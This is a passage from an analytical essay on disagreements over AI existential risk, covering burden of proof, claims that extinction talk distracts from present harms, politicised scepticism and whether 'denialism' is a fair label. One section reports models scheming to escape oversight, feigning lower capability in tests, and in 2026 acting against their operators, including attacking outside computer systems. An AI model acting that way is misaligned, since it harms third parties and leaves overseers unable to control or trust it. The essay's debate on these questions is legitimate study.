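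Shermer expects us to have more time. In 2017 he wrote that AI had developed much more slowly than predicted, leaving time to build in checks, and in 2024 that road signs would warn us of any sharp bend in its development. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that cars can't design better cars, whereas AI can help design better AI. That was conjecture in 2017, but AI agents now do some of this work, which makes the comparison with cars much less reassuring. Shermer had also quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked whether people wouldn't notice a machine takeover and turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt was warning of an existential risk from AI, though mostly from misuse.

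Richards and colleagues also compare worry about AI to Pascal's wager, the idea that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. They ask why, if the danger is plausible, researchers don't want to outlaw AI chips or bomb data centres. They suspect that most researchers would reject such measures because, at some level, they recognise that extinction is a distant prospect. But people can reject bombing for many other reasons, including that it is wrong and might start a war. The survey by Grace and colleagues later that year is better evidence of what researchers think, and its median of 5 percent is far higher than the tiny probability in Pascal's wager.

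Richards and colleagues also note that society spends little on asteroid defence because a strike is improbable. Astronomers know it is improbable because they have spent decades finding and tracking the large asteroids near Earth, so the example supports paying people to find out how big a risk is before deciding to ignore it. Richards and colleagues might not disagree. They are far from dismissing the risk, since they want some research on it to continue and deny only that it should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They are less careful about the standard of evidence. They warn that the unknowns "grow exponentially" as forecasts reach further ahead, yet they expect future AI to play an important part in clean power generation.

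### Whether safety culture will take care of it

Pinker argues that the doomsday stories don't explain why engineers would stop behaving like engineers. This claim faced a harder test in the 2020 debate than in his essay. He quoted Russell's own remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is simply called building bridges. AI that avoids idiotic disasters, he argued, is likewise just AI. He also objected that people would have to guard against "toxic killer gerbils" if they judged risks by multiplying a tiny probability by an infinite harm.

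Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, somebody should ask whether it was a good idea. His answer has some force because the investment in AI makes powerful AI more likely, and there is no comparable effort to breed the gerbils.

He repeated that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail. He said that assuming all will be well without discussing the problem was more like the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl. Pinker agreed that engineers should anticipate failures, and conceded that he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community". But he didn't think it was reasonable to plan for an AI that gives everyone tumours.

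Russell and Pinker disagreed less than their tone suggests. Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, since there would probably be early warnings, and people would respond by making the systems safe or restricting them. Both men forecast a good outcome and credited human caution for it. But Russell argued that warnings like his are part of that caution. If he is right, Pinker can't cite safety culture as a reason to stop listening to them, because they are part of how safety engineers prevent accidents.

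Pinker's advice to test a system thoroughly before giving it control of anything is sound but may not be enough. Russell gave the example of the Pentium chip, which Intel tested on billions of multiplications without finding a fault that made some of its answers wrong. Testing a powerful AI would be harder than testing a chip's arithmetic, because testers would have to check what happens when the AI acts on the world, including in situations they haven't thought of.

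The culture Pinker describes is also unevenly spread. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, find that organisations making predictions about crime, insurance and child abuse mostly still use decades-old statistical methods, largely because newer models are harder to test for every situation. This caution supports Pinker. Software companies have a different tradition. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, a former software engineer told Canadian politicians after the Cambridge Analytica scandal that the field had no safety culture comparable to air travel's. He thought it could acquire one, since the Wright brothers presumably didn't have one either, but aviation developed its safety culture by learning from decades of crashes.

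Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that AI is an existential risk only when combined with human carelessness, malice or stupidity, so ordinary measures against those failings will be enough. They reply that the failings may be too deep to correct, and that finding out which of them matter most might require studying the extreme scenarios.

### What 2025 and 2026 added

Sceptics can no longer say that AI systems work against the people in charge of them only in thought experiments. In 2025 Cappelen and colleagues pointed to tests in which leading models had schemed to escape oversight or pretended to be less capable than they were. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all reported that models had acted against their operators' intentions in real settings, including by attacking outside organisations' computer systems.

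These reports show that people can temporarily lose control of a capable system, that safeguards at leading companies fail, and that the operators may find out only afterwards. Every scenario for loss of control includes such failures early on, so part of the risk is no longer "purely hypothetical". The reports don't show that an AI has formed a lasting ambition of its own, or that one could hold out against people trying to stop it. The models were mostly pursuing tasks they had been given, and people regained control. An AI would need to be enormously more capable to permanently disempower humanity than to break into a company's computers, and we can't tell from the incidents so far how likely AI is to become that capable.

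How much the incidents should change a person's mind depends on what that person expected. Suppose someone thought there was a 10 percent chance that powerful AI will be very hard to control, and that such incidents were 90 percent likely if so. If they thought the incidents were 50 percent likely otherwise, their 10 percent should rise to about 17 percent. If they thought the incidents were only 5 percent likely otherwise, it should rise to about 67 percent. LeCun, who blames leaky sandboxes, can say that he would have expected failures like these from sloppy engineering, but people who had called them science fiction should revise their estimates more.

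Russell's 2020 forecast depended on early warnings and a strong response to them. The warnings have come, but it is too early to say that a strong response has followed.

### Who has to prove what

Experts disagree too much for their opinions to settle the matter. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) report in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* that three of five experts said no. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and LeCun differ so widely that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Each side therefore tends to ask the other for proof.

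Shermer rejects the precautionary principle, which he takes to require sceptics to show that a potential threat is harmless. He argues that nobody can prove a negative, that alarm is harmful in itself, and that a pause would delay life-saving drugs. Nobody can prove that AI will never cause a catastrophe, but regulators don't demand that kind of proof from drug companies either. They require a company to provide good evidence that its drug is safe enough. The possible delay to new drugs is a legitimate concern, but it is also a forecast. Shermer writes that medicine would benefit "unmeasurably" from AI, which is an odd claim to rely on in an argument about evidence.

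The two sides disagree partly because they apply rules from different professions. A scientist treats a new claim as unproven until data support it, to avoid false discoveries. A safety engineer treats a new design as unsafe until tests indicate otherwise, to avoid accidents such as bridge collapses. Both are conservative, the scientist about what to believe and the engineer about what to do. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that machine-learning researchers tend to be conservative about belief, and so filter out hypotheses that seem to lack evidence. This habit is good in research but bad when the same people are deciding what to build.

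Dung's rule that the burden of proof lies on neither side still seems right for the question of how likely a catastrophe is. It means that every confident answer needs support, including Soares's 90 percent and Huang's zero. On the question of what to do, the burden should depend on what a person is asking for. Someone who wants to halt AI research everywhere is asking patients to wait for treatments and needs strong evidence that the danger is large. A company that wants to release a far more capable system is exposing other people to whatever risk there is, so it should show that the system is safe enough. Someone who only wants more research on the danger is asking for very little, and needs to show only that the risk may not be tiny and that the research could help. The evidence available in 2026 is enough for that, though it is far too weak to establish that extinction is likely. Sceptics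 who object that there is no data have a particular reason to support the research, because research is how the data would be gathered.

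## Practical reasons for playing the risk down in public

Huang calls the doomsday talk of AI leaders "irresponsible", and LeCun calls talk of extinction "extremely destructive". These are complaints about the effects of the talk, and they could be justified even if the danger were real. Someone might privately accept that AI carries some existential risk but play it down in public because they think discussing it does more harm than good.

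This strategic reply removes the contradiction between the optimist's beliefs, since the optimist no longer believes that the risk is negligible, but it raises a question of candour. The mildest form of the reply involves no concealment. Stan (2026) reports in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about alarmism, but also said that AI labs must take responsibility for their risks and that the United States would propose an incident warning system with China. He objected to how people talk about the danger but did not deny that it exists.

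### The harm that the talk is supposed to do

The most common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called it a diversion, used by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. One expert in Field's survey thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". In September 2026, Bode wrote in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the press's obsession with doomsday was hiding a deadlier problem, the collapse of the regulators who are supposed to protect the public.

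The argument that existential risk distracts regulators depends partly on how large the risk is. In a 2023 article for Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained that AI companies' research misdirects regulators to "imaginary scenarios". Time spent on imaginary scenarios is wasted, but if the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, it is a second real problem, and regulators have to decide how to divide their time. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes the case without calling the danger imaginary. It grants that extinction would be bad but argues that a global priority should also be urgent, and asks whether extinction from AI is as pressing as a pandemic or the war in Ukraine.

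*Nature*'s editors had other reasons, which Swoboda and colleagues summarise. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and drives countries into a race that could end in a war fought with AI weapons. They also thought this image lets a few technology executives dominate the debate. Thorstad adds that politicians can use distant dangers to distract from their failure to deal with present ones.

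In a statement to a US Senate forum in 2023, Ng argued that some large companies have an interest in spreading fear of AI because they would rather not compete with open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Frightened governments might require a licence to build large AI models, and a group of volunteers couldn't afford the lawyers and paperwork that a large company could. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him as saying that licensing "would crush innovation", although he supported "thoughtful regulation". He also told the forum that some of the people spreading the fears were sincere. Even if he is right about the companies, a licence that protects them from competition could also make a catastrophe less likely.

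In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker worries that a "drumbeat of doom" encourages fatalism. He argues that people who think humanity is finished have no reason to give up fossil fuels or press governments about nuclear weapons. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that, with the future so grim, people had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. But the survey doesn't show that warnings made anyone give up, since people who are already withdrawn or unhappy may be more inclined to agree with both statements.

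Some people who want stricter control of AI also advise against leading with extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the threat to their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. On this view, a campaigner who privately fears superintelligence might do better to talk about unemployment.

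### The Distraction Argument

Critics usually assert that talk of extinction is a distraction without explaining how it distracts anyone. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their reasoning as an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI; it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation; it lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks; and it leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.
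2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The first premise is causal, and Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for it. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but rich industries had such influence long before anyone worried about AI. Tobacco and energy companies used theirs to make their products seem safer. Against the claim that companies steer debate towards the future, Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive publicly called its image generator's biased pictures "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

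The second premise is doubtful too, because attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. More money for AI could pay for work on both. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data may help with today's harms but do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. They still conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

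This is a fair verdict on the critics' evidence, but it doesn't establish that there has been no distraction. Swoboda and colleagues argue mostly from individual cases, and from signs that interest in AI's present harms has held steady or grown. It might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has done a lot to publicise the risk.)

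The failed Californian bill SB 1047 illustrates how hard it is to settle by example whether worrying about existential risk distracts from present harms. The bill would have required safety tests for the largest models and made companies liable for catastrophes. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI and found many of their claims bold but unsubstantiated, cite the bill as evidence that such worries have begun to shape policy. They also cite critics who think that bills like this steered American debate towards speculative threats. Swoboda and colleagues use the same bill to argue the opposite, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems. The deepfake laws show that California could still act on present harms, but nobody knows what else its legislators would have done with the time they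 spent on SB 1047.

### An experiment with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). After publicly registering their hypotheses, they ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

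In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

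If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate those harms lower. The table gives the main effects of reading the extinction headlines. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
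|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
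| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was a 0.42 drop in concern about immediate harms in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the third. An estimate based on the third experiment's figures makes a true fall of more than about a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale unlikely. In every group, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

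These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people can worry about only one kind of danger from AI. But the participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas critics such as Gebru object to years of coverage and its effect on people with power. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the tendency to treat AI as human, concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a minister who is equally worried about two problems may have time for only one bill. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present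 problems.

### Scepticism as a political tool

People may also play the risk down to protect their own profits or funding. Seth Baum examined this possibility in 2018, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*. He calls scepticism *politicised* when people express it publicly for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. Intellectual scepticism, which science depends on, does aim at understanding, and someone can have both aims when making a single remark.

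Baum's main precedent is the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, it promoted the idea that science hadn't settled whether smoking causes cancer, to keep governments from regulating cigarettes. Other industries later did the same over acid rain and global warming. Doubt was enough to delay regulation, so they didn't need to prove that their products were safe.

He thought the strategy could work even better for AI. The scientists who know most about the technology also build it, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco were also the experts on whether it causes cancer. Many computer scientists already doubt that superintelligence is possible, so a company wouldn't have to pay anyone to express that doubt. The uncertainty is also unusually hard to resolve, because climate science rests on fairly simple physics and the study of intelligence has nothing comparable. And some AI companies run the search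 engines and social networks where people get their information.

The other motive Baum describes is fear of losing research funding. Early AI researchers made grand predictions that failed, and after a critical report in 1973 the British Science Research Council slashed its support for the field. Another slump followed in the late 1980s. Researchers who remember these "AI winters" have reason to discourage talk of superintelligence, in case it raises expectations that the field can't meet. That is an understandable reason for caution in public, but someone who avoids mentioning extinction for fear of overselling AI should also avoid promising that it will cure every disease.

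In 2018 Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism. Nobody was running advertising campaigns, and most of the debate had the tone of ordinary scholarship. He thought much would depend on how profitable general-purpose AI became, and companies now have far more to lose from regulation. But a financial motive doesn't show that a particular sceptic is insincere, let alone wrong. Baum took no side on whether superintelligence would be dangerous, and accepted that politicised scepticism might do some good if it prevented harmful regulation. His distinction also applies to people who exaggerate the danger for political ends, as Ng accuses some large companies of doing.

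### Accepting the risk and opposing safety measures

A person can even oppose work on AI safety because they take the danger seriously. In *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) assume that AI is an existential threat, then ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which will improve her grip and help her climb higher. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because she will fall anyway, and from four feet she would only break a few bones.

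They apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. A safety failure will happen sooner or later. (They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.
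5. So people shouldn't provide the safety measures.

Suppose AI's power doubles every year, and the damage from a failure doubles with it. A safety measure that delays the first failure from year three to year six would then increase the damage eightfold, from 8 units to 64.

The obvious reply is that safety measures might prevent failure altogether. In this example, a measure would need more than a seven in eight chance of doing so to reduce the expected damage, because at exactly seven in eight the expected damage is 64 × 1/8, or 8, the same as without it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can become that reliable, because every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as a smaller target is harder to hit with a dart, whereas doing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched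 on average, danger would sometimes be ahead, and with a very powerful AI one such period might be enough for a catastrophe.

Another reply is that we could limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it, as a net does for a climber who falls. Critics of this reply accept that some such measures are worthwhile, but they think limiting the damage from a very powerful AI would face the same obstacles as preventing the failure, and that some harm, such as death, can't be undone.

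The argument's weakest point is its focus on the first failure. The paper itself gives a good counterexample. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much worse, because that attack is now on the town, but obviously you should save it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that with AI the later disasters aren't certain, and a small early one might frighten people into preventing them. That may be true, but then the case against a safety measure depends on how people would respond to the early disaster. If they would carry on as before, opposing the measure lets people die without preventing any later disaster. The authors agree that this calculation is complicated.

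Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne offer the argument as a puzzle and are surprised by how well it holds up. It shows that opposing a safety measure is poor evidence that someone denies the danger. Nielsen's worry that alignment research makes powerful AI easier to sell has the same structure. But the argument is of little use to an optimist who wants AI research to continue at full speed. If a safety measure is bad because it helps AI advance, as chalk helps a climber get higher, then so is everything else that helps AI advance, including better chips and more investment. The three authors mention a ban on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow.

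### Changing the subject and denying the risk

Practical reasons can justify talking about something else, but they can't justify saying that there is no risk. A committee of the UK's House of Lords directed attention to other threats without dismissing the danger. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation. It also said that catastrophic risks were less likely but could not be ruled out.

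Ng went further in September 2026, when he called the warnings science fiction and a public relations wave meant to shape regulation, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). If he is right about the public relations, that is a reason to distrust the companies and perhaps to oppose the rules they want. But it doesn't support his claim that the danger is science fiction, because companies can exploit a real danger as easily as an invented one.

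Ng and LeCun presumably believe what they say. If so, they aren't hiding anything, but they need evidence about the risk itself and can't rely on the effects of discussing it. The strategic reply is meant for someone who privately thinks the risk is real, and that person would be lying if they said "there is no risk", however good the motive.

Such lies would also make honest sceptics harder to believe. Suppose that 50 of a hundred experts think the risk is negligible and say so. If the other 50 admit to being worried, the public can assume that any expert who denies the risk means it. But if 25 of the worried experts deny it too, for the public's good, then a third of the 75 experts denying the risk don't believe what they are saying, and the public has no way to tell which ones.

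A person who keeps quiet for practical reasons still has to estimate the risk, in order to weigh the harm of talking against the harm a warning might prevent. If the chance of catastrophe is one in five million, as Thorstad thinks, even a little distraction may outweigh the benefit of discussing it. If the chance is 5 percent, the distraction would have to be enormous to justify silence. Pinker seems to accept that the size of the risk matters. After describing how constant warnings of doom affect people, he writes that their emotions are "irrelevant if the risks are real", and goes on to argue that the risks are exaggerated.

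In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and he criticises *Nature*'s editors for ignoring this point. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers had practical reasons for not wanting to hear this warning, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April to launch. Management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while NASA's engineers put the actual rate at about 1 in 100.

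Price suggests that an acceptable risk from AI could be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million. That is a thousand times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 threshold in the worked example above. He calls the figure very crude, and it is hard to apply because a passenger accepts that risk for a single flight, and it isn't clear what the equivalent of one flight would be for AI. His broader point, which doesn't depend on the number, is that *Nature*'s editors dismissed people warning of the danger as fearmongers without showing that it was small enough to ignore.

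He also thinks there is no need to choose between present and future dangers, because the same institutions will have to regulate both. An optimist who worries about distraction can therefore say openly that the existential risk is real but small, and that they would rather spend the next hour on deepfakes. If Hoes and Gilardi's participants are typical, hearing about existential risk won't make people care less about deepfakes.

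## Whether "denialism" is the right word

When Russell calls the dismissal of AI's existential risk "denial", he makes a claim about the people who hold that view as well as the view itself. In everyday speech, someone in denial refuses to face an unpleasant fact. Researchers who study the rejection of science use *denialism* more narrowly, for rejecting a well-supported conclusion with tactics that avoid the evidence, as tobacco companies did with the link between smoking and lung cancer. That is a much more serious accusation than inconsistency, because it implies that arguing with the person is pointless.

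### How the word entered the debate

Russell uses the word "denialism" loosely. In a passage of *Human Compatible* quoted in Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he writes that "a kind of denialism is emerging" among AI researchers. He compares them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff as fast as he can and promises his passengers that they will run out of petrol first. Russell also sorts the objections he hears from technical audiences into three groups. Some people deny that the problem is real. Others accept that it is real but say that nobody can solve it, that other things matter more or that it is best not to mention it. A third group proposes an instant solution. He calls some of the denials wishful thinking and others "more substantial", so a denial in his sense can be a respectable argument.

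Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, first wrote of an "AI risk denier" in 2015. His 2021 definition, adapted from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial, covers anyone who rejects, dismisses or unreasonably doubts what he calls "the scientific consensus on AI risk". He calls it "pure denialism" to deny that existing AI systems carry risks. For future superintelligence, he thinks "skepticism" is a reasonable word, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. LeCun, Ng and Pinker mostly doubt the dangers of future machines, so they count as sceptics by this rule. Yampolskiy doesn't always follow it. Later in the same paper, he calls the legitimacy of the risk from uncontrolled AI "undeniable" and finds it hard to see how a sharp mind could study the best literature and remain unconvinced.

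Two years later, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) defined the terms differently in a longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*. Their denialists dismiss the idea that AI is dangerous at all and hold that its benefits far outweigh any risks. Their sceptics accept some risk but doubt its extent and want more research. This makes praise for AI's promise part of the definition of denialism. It also changes how people such as LeCun are classified. He is a sceptic by the 2021 definition, because his doubts concern machines that nobody has built, but he comes close to being a denialist by the 2023 one, because he is not worried "at all" about extinction. Neither definition depends much on how a person argues, which matters most in the standard account.

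### The five marks

The standard account of denialism is *Denialism* (2009), by the public-health specialists Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee. It starts from a definition by the brothers Mark and Chris Hoofnagle, who say denialism uses rhetoric "to give the appearance of legitimate debate where there is none". Diethelm and McKee knew the harm denialism had done in South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki's denial that HIV causes AIDS left thousands of HIV-positive mothers without the drugs that would have protected their children.

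On this account, denialists use some or all of five methods in a concerted way. The table pairs an example of each method with a real dismissal of AI risk.

| Mark | Example from science denial | Dismissal of AI risk | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy claims | Tobacco companies called research on smoking the product of an "anti-smoking industry" | Big AI companies call AI dangerous to block open-source rivals | Loosely |
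| Fake experts | Philip Morris recruited scientists, whom it called "Whitecoats", to counter evidence on second-hand smoke | LeCun is not worried "at all" | No |
| Selective evidence | Opponents of vaccination cite a study of 12 children, although 10 of its 13 authors retracted the suggested link with autism | Etzioni's survey shows that experts see no threat | Partly |
| Impossible standards of proof | Philip Morris promoted a rule that would have discounted any exposure that didn't more than double the odds of disease | Machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will | Yes |
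| Faulty logic | Hitler supported some anti-smoking campaigns, so people who want tobacco control are Nazis | Nothing physical is infinite, including intelligence, so worries about superintelligence are overblown | Yes |

The conspiracy claim comes from *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an article on the website of DeepLearning.AI, Ng's education company. Diethelm and McKee accept that conspiracies happen but do not find it believable that an entire scientific community would take part in one. The article accuses some large companies of arguing for rules that would hurt their competitors, which companies often do. The accusation would become denialist if someone also used it to explain away the worries of professors like Russell, who have no AI product to protect.

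LeCun is not a fake expert, but Diethelm and McKee add that denialists also often denigrate real experts, and that does happen in this debate. Yampolskiy has collected insults aimed at people who warn about AI, including "fearmongers", "megalomaniacal" and "AI weenies". In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to AI "alarmists". People who warn about AI use insults too, including "denier".

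Etzioni's survey is a harder case. Russell and Dafoe accused him not only of misreading it but also of designing it so that respondents could be expected to choose "more than 25 years", then using that answer as a trap. He certainly chose the interpretation that suited him. But selectivity in Diethelm and McKee's sense means picking out an isolated paper, or attacking the weakest ones, when a large body of research points the other way. In 2016 there was hardly any research on expert opinion to select from. Unlike the tobacco industry, Etzioni also apologised for part of his article.

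The feature of denialism that fits best is the demand for impossible standards of proof. Russell says he has read or heard at conferences the argument that machines have never killed millions of people, and only a catastrophe could satisfy someone who makes it. An expert in Field's survey objected to a text about AI risk, arguing that trends "cannot be used to predict the future". Climate change deniers reason the same way when they reject all mathematical models because models are uncertain. Asking for *some* evidence is different, because global warming is documented by more than a century of temperature records, while the evidence on superintelligence consists of arguments and a few incidents involving much weaker systems.

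People who warn about AI can set impossible standards too. Yampolskiy wants developers to prove that their AI will be safe regardless of its abilities, where people use it or for how long. He admits that this is a very high standard and that the best anyone can hope for is to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior".

The remark about infinity is a red herring, because a machine could outwit people without being infinitely intelligent. Zuckerberg's claim that anyone arguing against AI is arguing against safer cars is a straw man. But bad arguments are too common to show that someone is a denialist. Yampolskiy makes one himself when he argues against scepticism by multiplying even the tiniest chance of superintelligence by the "infinite value of the Universe". The same reasoning would justify worrying about almost anything.

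So two of the marks clearly fit some of the remarks Russell collected, though he doesn't name most of the speakers. Nobody has shown that a prominent sceptic uses several of these methods in a concerted way, and in 2018 Baum found only hints of an organised effort.

It matters whether the label is right because Diethelm and McKee recommend that scientists expose denialists' tactics instead of arguing with them about the subject. They think normal debate is impossible with people who won't look at the evidence as a whole or accept the rules of logic. Their advice is sensible when the question is whether HIV causes AIDS, but on a question that is still open, it would excuse one side from answering the other.

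### Whether there is a consensus to deny

All of Diethelm and McKee's examples involve an overwhelming scientific consensus. Yampolskiy claims there is also one on AI risk, "in the AI Safety community, and beyond it". As evidence, he cites open letters with thousands of signatures, coalitions of AI companies and new research centres at leading universities. But open letters don't show how many people disagree, and most people in the AI safety community joined it because they thought the danger was real.

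The rest of his paper undermines the claim. He writes that the field of AI safety began outside academia precisely because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. He also argues that majority opinion doesn't settle facts, since two and two wouldn't make five even if every mathematician thought so, and most scientists were once wrong about continental drift. He is right about that, but it sits badly with a definition of denial as contradicting the consensus. (Diethelm and McKee observe that denialists, for their part, like to compare themselves to Galileo.)

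Field's and Grace's surveys both found that solid majorities of AI researchers favor taking AI's existential risk seriously, but researchers are nowhere near a consensus on how large the risk is. Field contrasts LeCun, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, with Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent.

The median estimate in Grace's survey was 5 percent, which is much closer to LeCun's figure than to Yampolskiy's. Percentages can mislead near zero, but comparing odds gives a similar result. A 5 percent chance is odds of 19 to 1 against, and a 99 percent chance is 99 to 1 in favour, so they differ by a factor of 1,881. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 differs from the median by a factor of about 526. A sceptic would have to put the risk at about 1 in 36,000 to be as far from the median as Yampolskiy is. If distance from expert opinion made someone a denialist,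 the word would apply to Yampolskiy before many of the people he criticises.

Even if every AI researcher surveyed put the existential risk at 5 percent, their agreement would have less authority than the consensus on smoking. Diethelm and McKee trust a scientific consensus because many scientists have studied the evidence independently and reached the same conclusion. Epidemiologists compared the deaths of smokers and non-smokers, whereas AI researchers who answer a survey are judging something that nobody has measured.

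### Builders and risk researchers

Yampolskiy replies that most AI researchers are the "wrong experts". Someone who knows everything about cement doesn't necessarily know where to put the emergency exits, although both subjects concern buildings. Likewise, he says, people who know how to build AI may not know whether it is safe.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who proposed the format of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, came to a similar conclusion. In *Facing AI extinction*, an article for *New Scientist*, he recalls assuming at first that AI researchers must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction. After ten years among them, he decided the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing by 2012, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had turned to narrower tasks, such as autonomous driving. When outsiders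 raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant, though in his experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

Field's survey partly supports this, since many respondents had at most heard of basic AI safety terms. But the safety researchers, in turn, knew slightly less than the others about machine learning, especially its harder concepts.

Knowing the safety terms also explains little about what people believed. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Field also asked about the alignment problem and scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems as they grow more capable than people). Familiarity with any of the three terms had almost no correlation (−0.06 to 0.09)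 with agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of three warnings, including one by Russell, or a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions then moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading also can't teach the subject in depth. Still, if sceptics were calm only because they had never heard the argument, reading Russell's warning should probably have changed their opinions more.

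The cement analogy somewhat overstates risk researchers' expertise. Specialists in emergency exits can study real fires and how people escaped from them, but nobody has studied a real machine that permanently escaped human control. Risk researchers know the arguments best, and some of them test how today's models behave. But whether a future machine would resist being switched off depends partly on how people build it. LeCun is as much an expert on that as anyone, so risk researchers and people who build AI can't reasonably dismiss each other as unqualified.

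### Why people who study the risk tend to believe in it

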